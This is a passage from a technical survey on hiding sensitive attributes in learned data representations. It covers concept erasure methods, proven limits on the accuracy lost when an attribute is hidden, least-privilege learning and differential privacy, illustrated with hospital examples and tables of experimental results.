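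Two other repairs did not solve the problem. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) equalises the means while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. In He and colleagues' tests, newly trained linear classifiers performed almost the same after this edit as after LEACE. Another method subtracts the average effect of the attribute from each patient's representation. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this made the tube easier for a neural network to detect than with no edit, because the method also subtracted the part of the difference that came from the diagnosis.

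### Attempts at nonlinear erasure

One approach replaces the linear probe with a neural network. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict the attribute, use its gradients to move each representation to the network's decision boundary, and repeat with a new network. As with adversarial censoring, a different network may still be able to recover the attribute.

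*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) instead compares the groups' whole distributions. It expands each representation into infinitely many nonlinear features, then measures the distance between the groups' averages. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, the averages of z are equal but those of z² are not, so this measure would detect the difference. The paper's method, LEOPARD, looks for a set of directions in which the distributions match and discards the rest. The user chooses how many directions to keep.

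Some earlier methods expanded the representations into nonlinear features and then erased the attribute linearly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this leaves the attribute exposed to an attacker who applies a further nonlinear function to the result. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small encoders to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. In their tests on biographies and tweets, attackers predicted the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the most successful earlier methods, and close to chance after Obliviator.

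Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use the same measure of dependence but add a decoder like that of Moyer and colleagues, which reconstructs the original representation from the edited one and the attribute. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the edited representation is independent of the attribute, no attacker can recover the attribute from it and no other edit that hides the attribute could retain more information. Training may not achieve either condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the original representation is independent of the attribute, which is false for a patient's sex if the representation includes height.

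The table compares results for BERT representations of the biographies. KRaM is an earlier nonlinear method. The figures come from two sets of experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Gender recovered (%) | Profession predicted (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 53.5 | 33.5 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
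| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 directions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 directions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder with decoder | about 56 | about 74 | Simai and colleagues |

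The loss of accuracy from hiding gender has shrunk quickly, which suggests that much of the earlier loss came from the methods and not from any real link between gender and profession. Akbari and colleagues found that the loss also depends on the model. Obliviator hid gender with only a mild loss of accuracy when it used representations from DeepSeek, a much larger language model, and had profession labels available.

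### Tests on large language models

The broadest comparison so far covers 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three attributes from each, one at a time: a biography's gender, whether a response was safe, and whether it was sycophantic. After LEACE, a newly trained neural probe still beat guessing the majority class by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Also removing the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most cut this to 8.9 points. The second example therefore matters in practice, although plenty of information remained even after this step.

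Their own method continues from there, following a neural probe's gradients but moving each representation only in directions in which similar, unedited representations vary. This is meant to keep the edited representations natural, so that they retain more of their other information. Avitan and colleagues allowed accuracy on a second task, such as predicting profession, to fall by at most five percentage points. Within this limit, their method brought the probe's accuracy on gender to within half a point of always guessing the majority gender in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none.

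These results come from one kind of probe, and Avitan and colleagues do not present them as a guarantee. They also chose the best stopping point for each method on the same test data they used to report results, which probably makes the iterative methods look somewhat better than they would on new data. Each new method in this field has won in tests run by its own inventors. Obliviator, for example, appeared to erase attributes almost completely in its first tests, but much less completely in later ones.

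Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear attacker without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and no practical test would find it.

An organisation can also edit representations inside a language model. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input of every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model. They started with the first layer because each edit changes what later layers receive. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. Grammar is central to predicting text, so erasing a patient's sex might increase the loss much less.

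### Several attributes, and what erasure does not delete

LEACE can handle several attributes at once. The hospital lists them side by side as labels, and the edit equalises the group means for each attribute. Erasing an attribute with k values removes at most k − 1 directions, so hiding sex and five ethnic groups would remove at most five of an encoder's 768. This protects each attribute separately but not their combinations. Older women and younger men could still differ from everyone else even if the averages for each sex and each age group were equal. To prevent that, the hospital would have to treat every combination as its own group, and some of these groups might contain very few patients.

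There is less evidence for nonlinear methods. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest summing one penalty per attribute but did not test this. Like the privacy funnel, all these methods are designed to preserve everything except the attributes chosen for removal, so they keep much more than the task needs.

"Concept erasure" has another meaning in research on language models. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), it means changing a model's weights so that the model can no longer reliably produce knowledge about a subject such as Harry Potter. The edits described above change the representations of people and leave the encoder's weights unchanged.

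Unlearning a training record aims to make a model behave as if that record had never been in the training data. Erasing sex from a hospital's representations doesn't do this, because the encoder keeps anything it memorised about a patient. Unlearning one patient's record would not stop the encoder from revealing other patients' sex.

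## How much usefulness must be given up

Hiding an attribute usually lowers accuracy on the task. Better methods have reduced this loss, but researchers have proved a minimum below which it cannot fall. If a hospital wants to hide one named attribute, the minimum depends on how strongly that attribute is linked to the task label. A much stricter limit, which works differently, applies if the hospital wants the representation to reveal nothing beyond the label.

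### The price of hiding one attribute

Suppose again that Y and S are yes-or-no facts that agree for 80% of people, and that each is equally likely to be yes or no. If the hospital requires Z to be independent of S, any prediction based on Z is also independent of S, so the provider predicts "yes" for the same share p of people whether their S is yes or no. But Y is actually yes for 80% of people with S = yes and 20% of people with S = no.

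If 80% of a group should get a "yes" and a share p does, at least |0.8 − p| of the group gets a wrong prediction. In the other group, at least |p − 0.2| does. Adding the two error rates gives

error (S = yes) + error (S = no) ≥ |0.8 − p| + |p − 0.2| ≥ 0.6.

Because the groups are equally large, the average error is at least 30%. No encoder or classifier can therefore exceed 70% accuracy, however much data or computing it uses.

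An encoder can reach 70% accuracy if the record determines both Y and S. In each group, it correctly outputs "yes" for 20% of people and "no" for another 20%, and outputs "unknown" for the remaining 60%. Each output is equally common in both groups, so it reveals nothing about S. The provider is right about the 40% whose labels it receives and guesses correctly for about half of the rest. Y equals S for everyone marked "unknown", so revealing their labels would also reveal S.

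Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a general rule: if predictions are independent of the attribute, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. Zhao and Gordon were studying fairness, where this independence is called demographic parity and means, for example, that a bank approves the same share of men and women.

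A hospital might accept a little leakage in return for better predictions. In this case, Zhao and Gordon's minimum for the sum of the error rates falls by the advantage of the best possible attacker. An attacker's advantage is the share of people with S = yes for whom the attacker guesses "yes", minus the same share among people with S = no. In the 80% example, if the best attacker is right 60% of the time, the advantage is 0.2, so the error rates add up to at least 0.4 and task accuracy can be at most 80%. Each further percentage point of task accuracy raises the attacker's accuracy by at least one point. When task accuracy reaches 100%, the attacker's accuracy reaches 80%, which is the fundamental leakage.

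The rule sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, so overall accuracy can stay high if one group is small. Suppose only 1% of patients have S = yes, with the same base rates of 80% and 20%. The provider could make no errors for the other 99% and be wrong about 60% of the small group, which is worse than random guessing. Overall accuracy would be 99.4%. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that at least one group must have an error rate no lower than half the difference in base rates, which is 30% here.

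That paper also considers weaker conditions that a perfect predictor can meet even when base rates differ. One, equalised odds, requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true label. In privacy terms, this permits fundamental leakage, which is what the label itself reveals about the attribute, and forbids only what the prediction adds. The 70% limit therefore comes from trying to hide the fundamental leakage.

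### An earlier comparison of methods

Zhao, Chi and colleagues, in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2020), proved a similar bound for privacy:

error (S = yes) + error (S = no) ≥ ½ (√D − √A)².

Here A is the best attacker's advantage, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the distribution of labels differs between the groups. The bound applies when A is no larger than D. In the 80% example, D is 0.28. With A = 0, the errors sum to at least 0.14, so accuracy is at most 93%. This limit is correct but much less informative than the limit of 70%. With an advantage of 0.1, the bound allows 99% accuracy, compared with 75% under Zhao and Gordon's rule.

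Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on an attacker's error rate. If H bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no attribute remain after seeing Z, any attacker without other information is wrong at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)) of the time. When H is one bit, the bound is 19%, although the true error rate is 50%. In their experiments, they estimated H from the loss of the best attacker they had trained. A better attacker would have a lower loss, so both the estimate and the resulting bound may be too high.

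Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on US census records and 23,705 photographs of faces, with ten runs for each. Five methods were designed to hide an attribute, two were ordinary representation-learning methods, and two used differential privacy. They concluded that adversarial training gave the best trade-off. Differential privacy has a different aim, and the two methods based on it either lost a lot of accuracy or added too little noise to hide the attribute.

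The table shows results, in percent, for gradient reversal at its strongest setting. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Hidden attribute | Blind guess | Attacker, no censoring | Attacker, censoring | Income, no censoring | Income, censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.6 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| Over 35 years old | 54.6 | 71.9 | 53.8 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
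| College education | 54.6 | 70.9 | 55.3 | 84.9 | 85.0 |

Income predictions became at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate, and hiding education did not reduce accuracy. This is consistent with the theory. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, and the differences by age and education were similar. With these base rates, the maximum accuracy under Zhao and Gordon's rule is between 89% and 94%, depending on the attribute. The models reached only about 85% without censoring, so the rule did not require any loss of accuracy.

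The result for gender is weaker evidence than it looks. Men outnumbered women two to one in the data, and 62% of low earners were men. An attacker who knew everyone's true income would therefore do best by guessing "man" every time, and would be right 67.5% of the time, even though income is clearly linked to gender. To avoid this problem, Zhao and colleagues defined advantage as a difference between groups, but their detailed results for different censoring strengths give only accuracy.

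Training can also reduce accuracy far more than the theory requires. In Zhao and Gordon's test on the census records, a classifier trained without an adversary predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 18.9 percentage points. Adversarial training cut this difference to 3.2 points and raised the error rate from 15.7% to 16.6%. Giving the adversarial term ten times the weight raised the error rate to 20.1% but cut the difference only to 2.8 points.

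*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) found the pattern predicted by the theory when it tested photographs of celebrities. Accuracy fell significantly for attributes strongly correlated with the private information, such as gender, and stayed high for those with little correlation, such as gestures. For linear classifiers, He and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the loss from LEACE that uses only statistics from before the edit. Its predictions tracked the actual losses across their 85 pairs of celebrity attributes, so an organisation could estimate the loss before erasing anything.

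### Newer limits, measured in bits

Concept erasure is meant to remove S and preserve the rest of the record, whatever the task. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows how much it can preserve when each record belongs to only one group. If Z reveals nothing about S, the identity behind Moyer and colleagues' method becomes I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|S), so Z can keep at most H(X|S), the uncertainty about the record that remains once S is known.

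Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely records, half of them women's. Identifying a record takes ten bits, one of which gives the patient's sex, so Z can keep at most nine if it reveals nothing about sex. The hospital can reach this limit by pairing each woman's record with a man's and releasing only the pair's number. Real records are not equally common, so the paper's method looks for the closest match between the two groups' probabilities. Finding the best match is computationally hard, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of it. The method outperformed earlier ones on several datasets, including representations from GPT-4.

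If the hospital keeps more than nine bits, each extra bit reveals at least one bit about the patient's sex. Even the nine bits may not include the information it needs. For example, if a pair consists of a sick woman and a healthy man, the pair's number doesn't show whether the patient is sick.

*Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) adds a task label to the problem and maximises the representation's information about it, while capping both the leakage about the sensitive attribute S and the total information about the record. The paper gives upper bounds on how much label information any encoder can keep, and lower bounds that some encoder can achieve, usually by adding randomness.

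*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a lower bound for encoding many people together. If the encoder can read everyone's label and sensitive attribute, some output for n people reveals nothing about S and keeps at least

n H(Y|S) − log₂(n I(S;Y) + 3.4) − 1

bits about the labels. For 1,000 people in the 80% example, this is about 713 of the 1,000 bits. The encoder with the "unknown" output, which treats people separately, keeps 400. But predictions for individual patients are still at most 70% accurate, because the earlier argument applies to each of them. The additional bits describe patterns across many patients' labels, which might interest a statistician but would not help a doctor treat one patient. The encoder would also need to know the labels already.

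Similar limits apply to network data, where the sensitive fact may be who is connected to whom. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) proves that a representation that keeps all the information relevant to the label must generally retain some information about these connections. Such a representation may also retain far more of this information than the task needs, so keeping everything relevant to the label does not by itself protect privacy.

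### Hiding everything except the label

All these results require someone to choose S. Stadler and colleagues studied the more ambitious promise that a representation contains what the task needs and nothing else. An encoder satisfies their least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

(chance of guessing S from Z and Y) / (chance of guessing S from Y) ≤ 2^γ.

Both chances assume the best possible attacker, and S can be any fact linked to the representation Z only through the record and the label. Z adds nothing to what the label reveals when γ = 0, and can at most double an attacker's chance of guessing S correctly when γ = 1.

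Dividing by the chance of guessing the sensitive attribute S from the task label Y accounts for fundamental leakage, which is what the label itself reveals about S. Stadler and colleagues first considered comparing the attacker with a blind guess. Under that definition, any useful encoder would fail trivially, because it would leak any attribute almost identical to the label.

The principle is easy to satisfy when the record determines the label. The encoder can calculate the label and send only that, which gives γ = 0. But the right label is often uncertain. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and people disagree about whether a face is attractive. Stadler and colleagues proved that if every label has some chance, however small, of occurring with every record, an encoder that satisfies the principle with parameter γ cannot have a utility above γ. This holds whether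 utility means mutual information with the label or the gain in accuracy over a blind guess. An encoder with γ = 0 is useless because its output must be unrelated to the record.

The proof uses maximal leakage. For an attacker who already knows the label, the formula is

log₂ max_y Σ_z max_x P(z|x),

where the inner maximum covers only the records x that are possible with label y. Under the assumption, every record is possible with every label. Knowing the label then rules out no records, so the formula gives the same result as for an attacker who doesn't know it.

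The remaining steps compare this leakage with utility. Since the encoder computes Z from X alone, Z cannot leak more about Y than it does about X. Maximal leakage is also never lower than mutual information or the gain in accuracy. Writing L for maximal leakage, the whole argument is

utility ≤ L(Y→Z) ≤ L(X→Z) = L(X→Z | Y) ≤ γ.

Under this assumption, none of the leakage disappears once the attacker knows the label. This equality is surprising, since one might expect a large part of the leakage to disappear.

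### A one-bit example

Suppose the record X is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label Y is the same bit, but flipped at random 10% of the time. The encoder sends the bit unchanged, so Z = X.

The provider predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess, so utility is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. Each of the two outputs has a probability of 1 for one of the records, so the sum in the leakage formula is 2 and the leakage is one bit. Utility is lower than leakage, as the theorem requires.

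If the label is never flipped, it equals the record. Z then adds nothing for someone who knows the label, so the leakage beyond the label is zero. But a flip rate of one in a million is enough to raise this leakage to one bit.

| How often the label is flipped | Utility (bits) | Gain about the record (bits) | Largest gain about any attribute (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One time in a million | 1.00 | 0.0000014 | 1 |
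| One time in ten | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 |

The leakage jumps because the formula depends only on which records are possible with a given label, not on how likely they are. The label 1 rules out the record 0 when there are no flips, but even very rare flips make that record possible.

At a flip rate of 10%, an attacker who knows the label can already guess the record correctly 90% of the time. Seeing Z raises this to 100%, a gain of only 0.15 bits (log₂(1/0.9)), so the record itself does not account for the jump.

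An attribute that does reach one bit has to be made up. One example is a number from 1 to 10 assigned to each person. People whose label was flipped get a 10, and everyone else gets a random number from 1 to 9. All ten numbers are equally common and independent of the label, so an attacker who knows only the label guesses the number correctly 10% of the time. An attacker who also has Z can see whether the label was flipped. For the 10% of people whose label was flipped, the attacker knows the number is 10. For the other 90%, the attacker has a one-in-nine chance of guessing it, which adds another 10%. The attacker is therefore right 20% of the time, exactly double the rate without Z.

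With one flip in a million, the same construction needs a million numbers, and the attacker's chance rises from one in a million to two in a million. This doubling counts as a full bit, although such a small increase would not worry a patient.

The result in this example also depends on what users are assumed to reveal anyway. Z is the best possible prediction of the label, so a provider that receives only the prediction still violates the principle at any γ below 1. This is because the definition compares Z with the true label, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. If it compared Z with the model's own prediction, which the record determines, sending only the prediction would leak nothing extra.

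A yes-or-no prediction has only two possible values, so sending it alone can leak at most one bit about any attribute. The leakage required by the theorem for a yes-or-no task is also at most one bit, because utility cannot exceed one bit. The theorem is therefore no reason for an encoder for such a task to send hundreds of numbers that reveal much more.

### Do real attributes leak?

The made-up numbers raise the objection that the theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, and it may be one nobody cares about. Stadler and colleagues address this in their experiments by testing only ordinary attributes.

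The researchers used the 13,143 photographs in LFWA+ and 12 of its labels, including "smiling", "oval face" and "male". They chose partly subjective labels so that the theorem's assumption was plausible. Each label served in turn as the task while an attacker tried to infer the others. The encoder was a small image-recognition network, and the attacker saw the output of its last hidden layer. They repeated every experiment five times and averaged the results.

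For every task, the attacker learned more about at least one other attribute than the model learned about the task, not counting what the label itself revealed. A model trained to recognise smiles helped the attacker infer whether a person was white. One trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender, and one trained to recognise heavy makeup revealed pale skin and attractiveness.

The researchers then used gradient reversal to censor the attribute that had leaked most in each model. Leakage of that attribute fell, but leakage of another attribute then exceeded the model's utility.

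The pattern was the same with a larger network, with features from earlier layers, and with the model updates that devices send in federated learning. It also appeared in a sample of 5.2 million hospital records from Texas. Another test used a different adversarial method on census records and measured leakage of age, education, race and sex. For two of these attributes, the leakage exceeded the utility for predicting income.

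These results show that the practical problem is larger than the objection implies, since ordinary encoders do leak attributes people care about. But the results do not show that every useful encoder must leak them. The networks learned to do the task either alone or while hiding one attribute. None learned to hide all 11 others at once, and other methods might have done better.

A leak can also be small and still be "more than the utility". If guessing the most common label is right for 75% of people and a model is right for 85%, the model's utility is 0.18 bits. If an attacker can guess an attribute correctly 86% of the time instead of 75%, the leak already exceeds this. Whether that is harmful depends on the attribute and who the attacker is.

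There is still a good reason to consider every attribute, because different attackers may want different features, as *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) points out. For example, a hospital that shares representations with many companies can't test for every attribute that might be valuable to one of them in ten years.

### Ways around the theorem

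One of two ways Stadler and colleagues suggest to get a better trade-off is to look for tasks where some labels are impossible for some records. The label then rules out part of the data, and the leakage beyond what the label reveals can be lower than the total leakage. The extreme case is a label that the record fully determines, such as whether a patient is over 65 when the record includes a date of birth. They left the question of how much can be gained in less extreme cases to future work. The one-bit example is a reason for caution, because a single mislabelled record in a million may be enough for the theorem to apply again.

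The other option is to protect fewer attributes, for example only those that an attacker could identify with a reasonable amount of computing. This would probably exclude the made-up numbers, but Stadler and colleagues note that it would require different mathematics. It would also give up the promise that a representation reveals "nothing else".

Newer work has mostly gone further in this direction and returned to a single attribute. He and colleagues, for example, worked out the most that the label alone can tell an attacker about one sensitive attribute. Measured by AUC, this ceiling is

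½ + ½ |difference in base rates|,

or 0.8 in the 80% example. If a representation reveals nothing beyond the label, no attacker can exceed the ceiling. An attacker who does exceed it has therefore found additional leakage. One who stays below it has proved nothing, as the chest-tube test showed.

A hospital will usually want to protect more than one attribute but not all of them. Zhao and Gordon note that their rule extends to attributes with more than two values, so the hospital can treat each combination of, say, sex and age group as one value. The loss of accuracy can only stay the same or rise as the hospital protects more attributes, because smaller groups tend to differ more. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women have a disease, but 40% of older men and 5% of younger women do. If the hospital hides only sex, the error rates for men and women add up to at least 10%, but if it hides age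 too, the error rates for older men and younger women add up to at least 35%.

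## What differential privacy protects and what it leaves open

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what a computation releases, whichever attribute an attacker wants to learn. Censoring and concept erasure instead hide a particular attribute.

### One person's effect on the result

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes an attack that combines two harmless-looking counts. Someone asks a medical database how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. Both counts may cover thousands of people, but the difference between them reveals whether X has the trait. Data minimisation doesn't prevent this, because a hospital that wants to count people with the trait needs to keep that data. Screening the questions is also unreliable, because refusing to answer can itself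 reveal information, and checking whether a series of questions amounts to an attack may take too much computation.

Differential privacy adds random noise to each count, so the difference no longer shows reliably whether X has the trait. Formally, an algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs O,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

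The privacy parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of a result. A second parameter, δ, usually tiny (such as 0.00001), allows a small excess over this limit. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can make a result at most 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. In the central version of differential privacy, a trusted organisation collects everyone's full records and randomises only what it releases.

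Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover someone. That person's chance of getting insurance is almost the same whether or not their record is in the database.

*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two further properties that make the definition practical. Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the output further, and the privacy losses of separate releases add up, so ten releases with ε = 0.1 together satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1. An organisation can therefore set a total ε in advance and stop releasing results once it is used up. Some such limit is unavoidable because, as Dwork and Roth point out, overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy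 under any method.

### Training with noisy gradients

To train a neural network with central differential privacy, the provider usually adds noise to the gradients. At each step, it picks a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each one. It then shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length. With a limit of 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This limits how much any one record can change the model's weights at each step. The provider adds up the gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total and uses the result to update the weights. It also tracks the accumulated privacy loss and stops training before that loss exceeds the chosen ε.

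Under central differential privacy, the provider still reads every record in full. The method limits what a result reveals about one person's presence in the data, while data minimisation limits what that person hands over. Suppose a hospital records its patients' religion without needing it and trains a model with differential privacy. The model will reveal very little about any one patient's religion, but a thief who breaks into the hospital's database can read all of it. Another hospital might collect only the three columns it needs, but if it trains a model without differential privacy and the model memorises an unusual patient's record, the model may still expose that patient.

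Adding noise to gradients, like any measure that covers only the training data, does not protect patients who arrive later for a prediction. Whether the model itself counts as anonymous is a separate legal question.

### What a private survey still reveals

Suppose researchers survey 100,000 people who share a visible trait, and 90% of them have a hidden condition. One person's answer can change this share by at most 1/100,000, or 0.00001. To satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the researchers add random noise with a typical size of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. They might publish 90.01%.

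Taking part in the survey carries very little risk. An attacker might know everyone else's answers and think the remaining participant is 90% likely to have the condition. After reading the published figure, the attacker will be between 89.1% and 90.9% sure.

But anyone who meets a stranger with the trait can now guess that the stranger has the condition, and will be right about 90% of the time if the survey was representative. The guess is just as accurate for people who refused to take part. A stricter setting would barely help, because even with ε = 0.01 the typical noise is only 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point.

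### Science or a breach of privacy?

Dwork argues that such a survey does not violate anyone's privacy. In her example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker named Mary rise. They rise whether or not Mary was in the study, so the harm comes from the finding, not her participation. The finding may also help her, for example by persuading her to quit. Differential privacy aims to ensure that any harm to Mary comes only from the conclusions of a study.

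This argument became important in a dispute over the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues had used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the new protection as without it, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the protection might not be universal. In June 2021 ten experts, including Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the method was working as it should. They argued that a prediction of this kind changes when a person moves house, so it describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than the individual. They added that if such predictions counted as privacy violations, science would too.

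The survey would be a breach under an older definition, which Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024) trace to Dalenius (1977) in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* Dalenius defined a disclosure as any case where published statistics make it possible to determine someone's record more accurately than before. Almost any informative survey counts as a disclosure under this definition, because some people's visible traits will be related to its findings.

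*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) cites a 2016 essay by McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, for the view that statistical inference is science. Jayaraman and Evans accept this view when the pattern is already public, since an attacker could make the same guess without the new release. They argue that releasing a pattern that is not public creates a real risk. A person whose condition becomes known suffers the same harm whether it was inferred from a population pattern or from their own record, and they cannot prevent the first by withholding their data.

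Dwork and her colleagues judge privacy by whether using a person's record made that person worse off, which an organisation can control by adding noise, whereas their critics are concerned with what others can now find out about the person. Data minimisation can address some of the critics' concern, for instance by withholding the visible trait from a recipient who does not need it, but not when the trait is plain to see.

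### Does a model tell an attacker anything new?

Imputation fills in missing values from known patterns. Jayaraman and Evans tested whether attacks on a trained model achieve more than imputation. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 hospital records from Texas to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker knew everything about 10,000 of these patients except their ethnicity, and had to pick the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. Picking at random would be right 28% of the time.

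The attacker also had between 50 and 5,000 complete records of other patients to learn the general pattern from. Some attackers had no access to the model, some could send it inputs and see its confidence in each answer, and others could inspect its internal workings. This last group looked for the ten artificial neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with being Hispanic. Attackers with access to the model combined what they learned from it with imputation. The table shows the percentage of picks that were correct.

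| Attacker's access | 5,000 other records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, imputation only | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Inputs and outputs | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Internal workings | 64 | 51 | 50 |
| Internal workings, model trained with differential privacy | 62 | 57 | 52 |

Access to the model made no clear difference to an attacker who had 5,000 other records. Among attackers with only 50, one who could inspect the model was right twice as often as one who could not. The attacker could learn from the model a pattern it had found in its 50,000 patients, much as a reader could learn it from the published survey.

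Training with differential privacy (ε = 1) did not reduce this risk, and the differences between the last two rows are within the margin of error. It lowered the model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%. In a similar test on census records, accuracy stayed at 86%, but the neurons' correlation with the hidden attribute rose slightly.

Jayaraman and Evans also found that the attacks worked about as well on people outside the training data. When they removed the most exposed patients, roughly 39 people, from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other patients had become exposed. A patient worried about this kind of inference therefore gains little by opting out. Limiting access to the model's internals would help more, since attackers who saw only inputs and outputs rarely did clearly better than imputation.

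These results come from small networks and two datasets, but they agree with the theory. Differential privacy limits the difference between an attacker's success rates on people inside and outside the training data, but both rates can still be high.

### Randomising each person's answer

Local differential privacy removes the need for a trusted collector, because people randomise their own data before sending it. For any two possible records x and x′ and any output z, it requires

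Pr[z | x] ≤ e^ε Pr[z | x′].

The simplest example is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 to get honest answers to sensitive survey questions. *Randomized response, differential privacy, and the elusive biased coin* (2015) uses the example of an untrusted statistician who wants to know how many people use drugs. Each person's phone reports the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, the phone reports the true answer 73% of the time. A "yes" is then e (about 2.72) times as likely from a drug user as from anyone else, which is the highest ratio that differential privacy allows at this ε. Anyone who reported "yes" can plausibly say that the phone changed the answer.

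The statistician can still estimate the total. If a share p of people use drugs, the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.27 + 0.46p. When 36% of reports are "yes", the best estimate of p is about 20%. With 100,000 people, the randomisation gives this estimate a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points. In the central version, with the same ε, it would be about 0.0014 percentage points, because the noise is added only once, to the total.

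Even the local version reveals the survey's finding. If all 100,000 participants randomised their answers with ε = 0.1, the estimate would typically be off by about three percentage points. That is accurate enough to show that most people with the trait have the condition.

The reported answer is much less likely to be right when a question has more possible answers. With k possible answers, the phone reports the right one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. With ε = 1 and 100 possible answers, it reports the right answer only 2.7% of the time and each wrong answer about 1% of the time. A medical record has far more than 100 possible values, so randomising a whole record this way would leave almost nothing but noise.

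When a survey uses local differential privacy, the noise added to each record averages out over many people. A patient who wants a prediction has only one record, so there is nothing to average. If a yes-or-no label is equally likely to be either, predictions from any encoder that satisfies local differential privacy with ε = 1 can be right at most 73% of the time. Staab and colleagues accordingly dismissed it for predictions in 2023, but their later survey lists it as possible, with an upper limit on utility.

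Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each person adds a little noise and cryptography lets the collector see only the total. Staab and colleagues note that this requires extra infrastructure.

### Is least privilege a cheaper alternative?

Stadler and colleagues proved that an encoder satisfying local differential privacy at level ε also satisfies the least-privilege principle at the same level. They replaced e with 2 in the definition of local differential privacy so both levels are in bits.

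The proof follows from the formula for maximal leakage. Choose any record x₀. The definition requires P(z|x) to be at most 2^ε P(z|x₀) for every record x, including the one most likely to produce z. Adding up over all outputs gives

Σ_z max_x P(z|x) ≤ 2^ε Σ_z P(z|x₀) = 2^ε,

because the probabilities of all outputs for x₀ add up to 1. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the sum on the left, so it is at most ε bits. Knowing the task label can only rule out some records, which cannot raise the sum.

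In the more common definition of differential privacy, which uses powers of e, a parameter of 1 limits leakage to 1.44 bits. Randomised response with 100 possible answers leaks 1.42 bits, close to that limit, while the yes-or-no version leaks only 0.55 bits.

In 2019, Melis and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced accuracy too much in their setting, and suggested that least-privilege learning might prevent unwanted inferences with less loss of accuracy. Stadler and colleagues conclude that it cannot, at least when every label is possible for every record. By their theorem, an encoder's utility cannot exceed its least-privilege level, and the same limit applies to local differential privacy.

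But two methods with the same ceiling can differ in how close they get to it. In the earlier one-bit example, with 10% of labels flipped, an encoder that sends the bit unchanged satisfies least privilege at a level of one bit, and the provider is right 90% of the time. Under local differential privacy at the same level, the encoder can send the true bit at most two-thirds of the time, so the provider is right 63% of the time.

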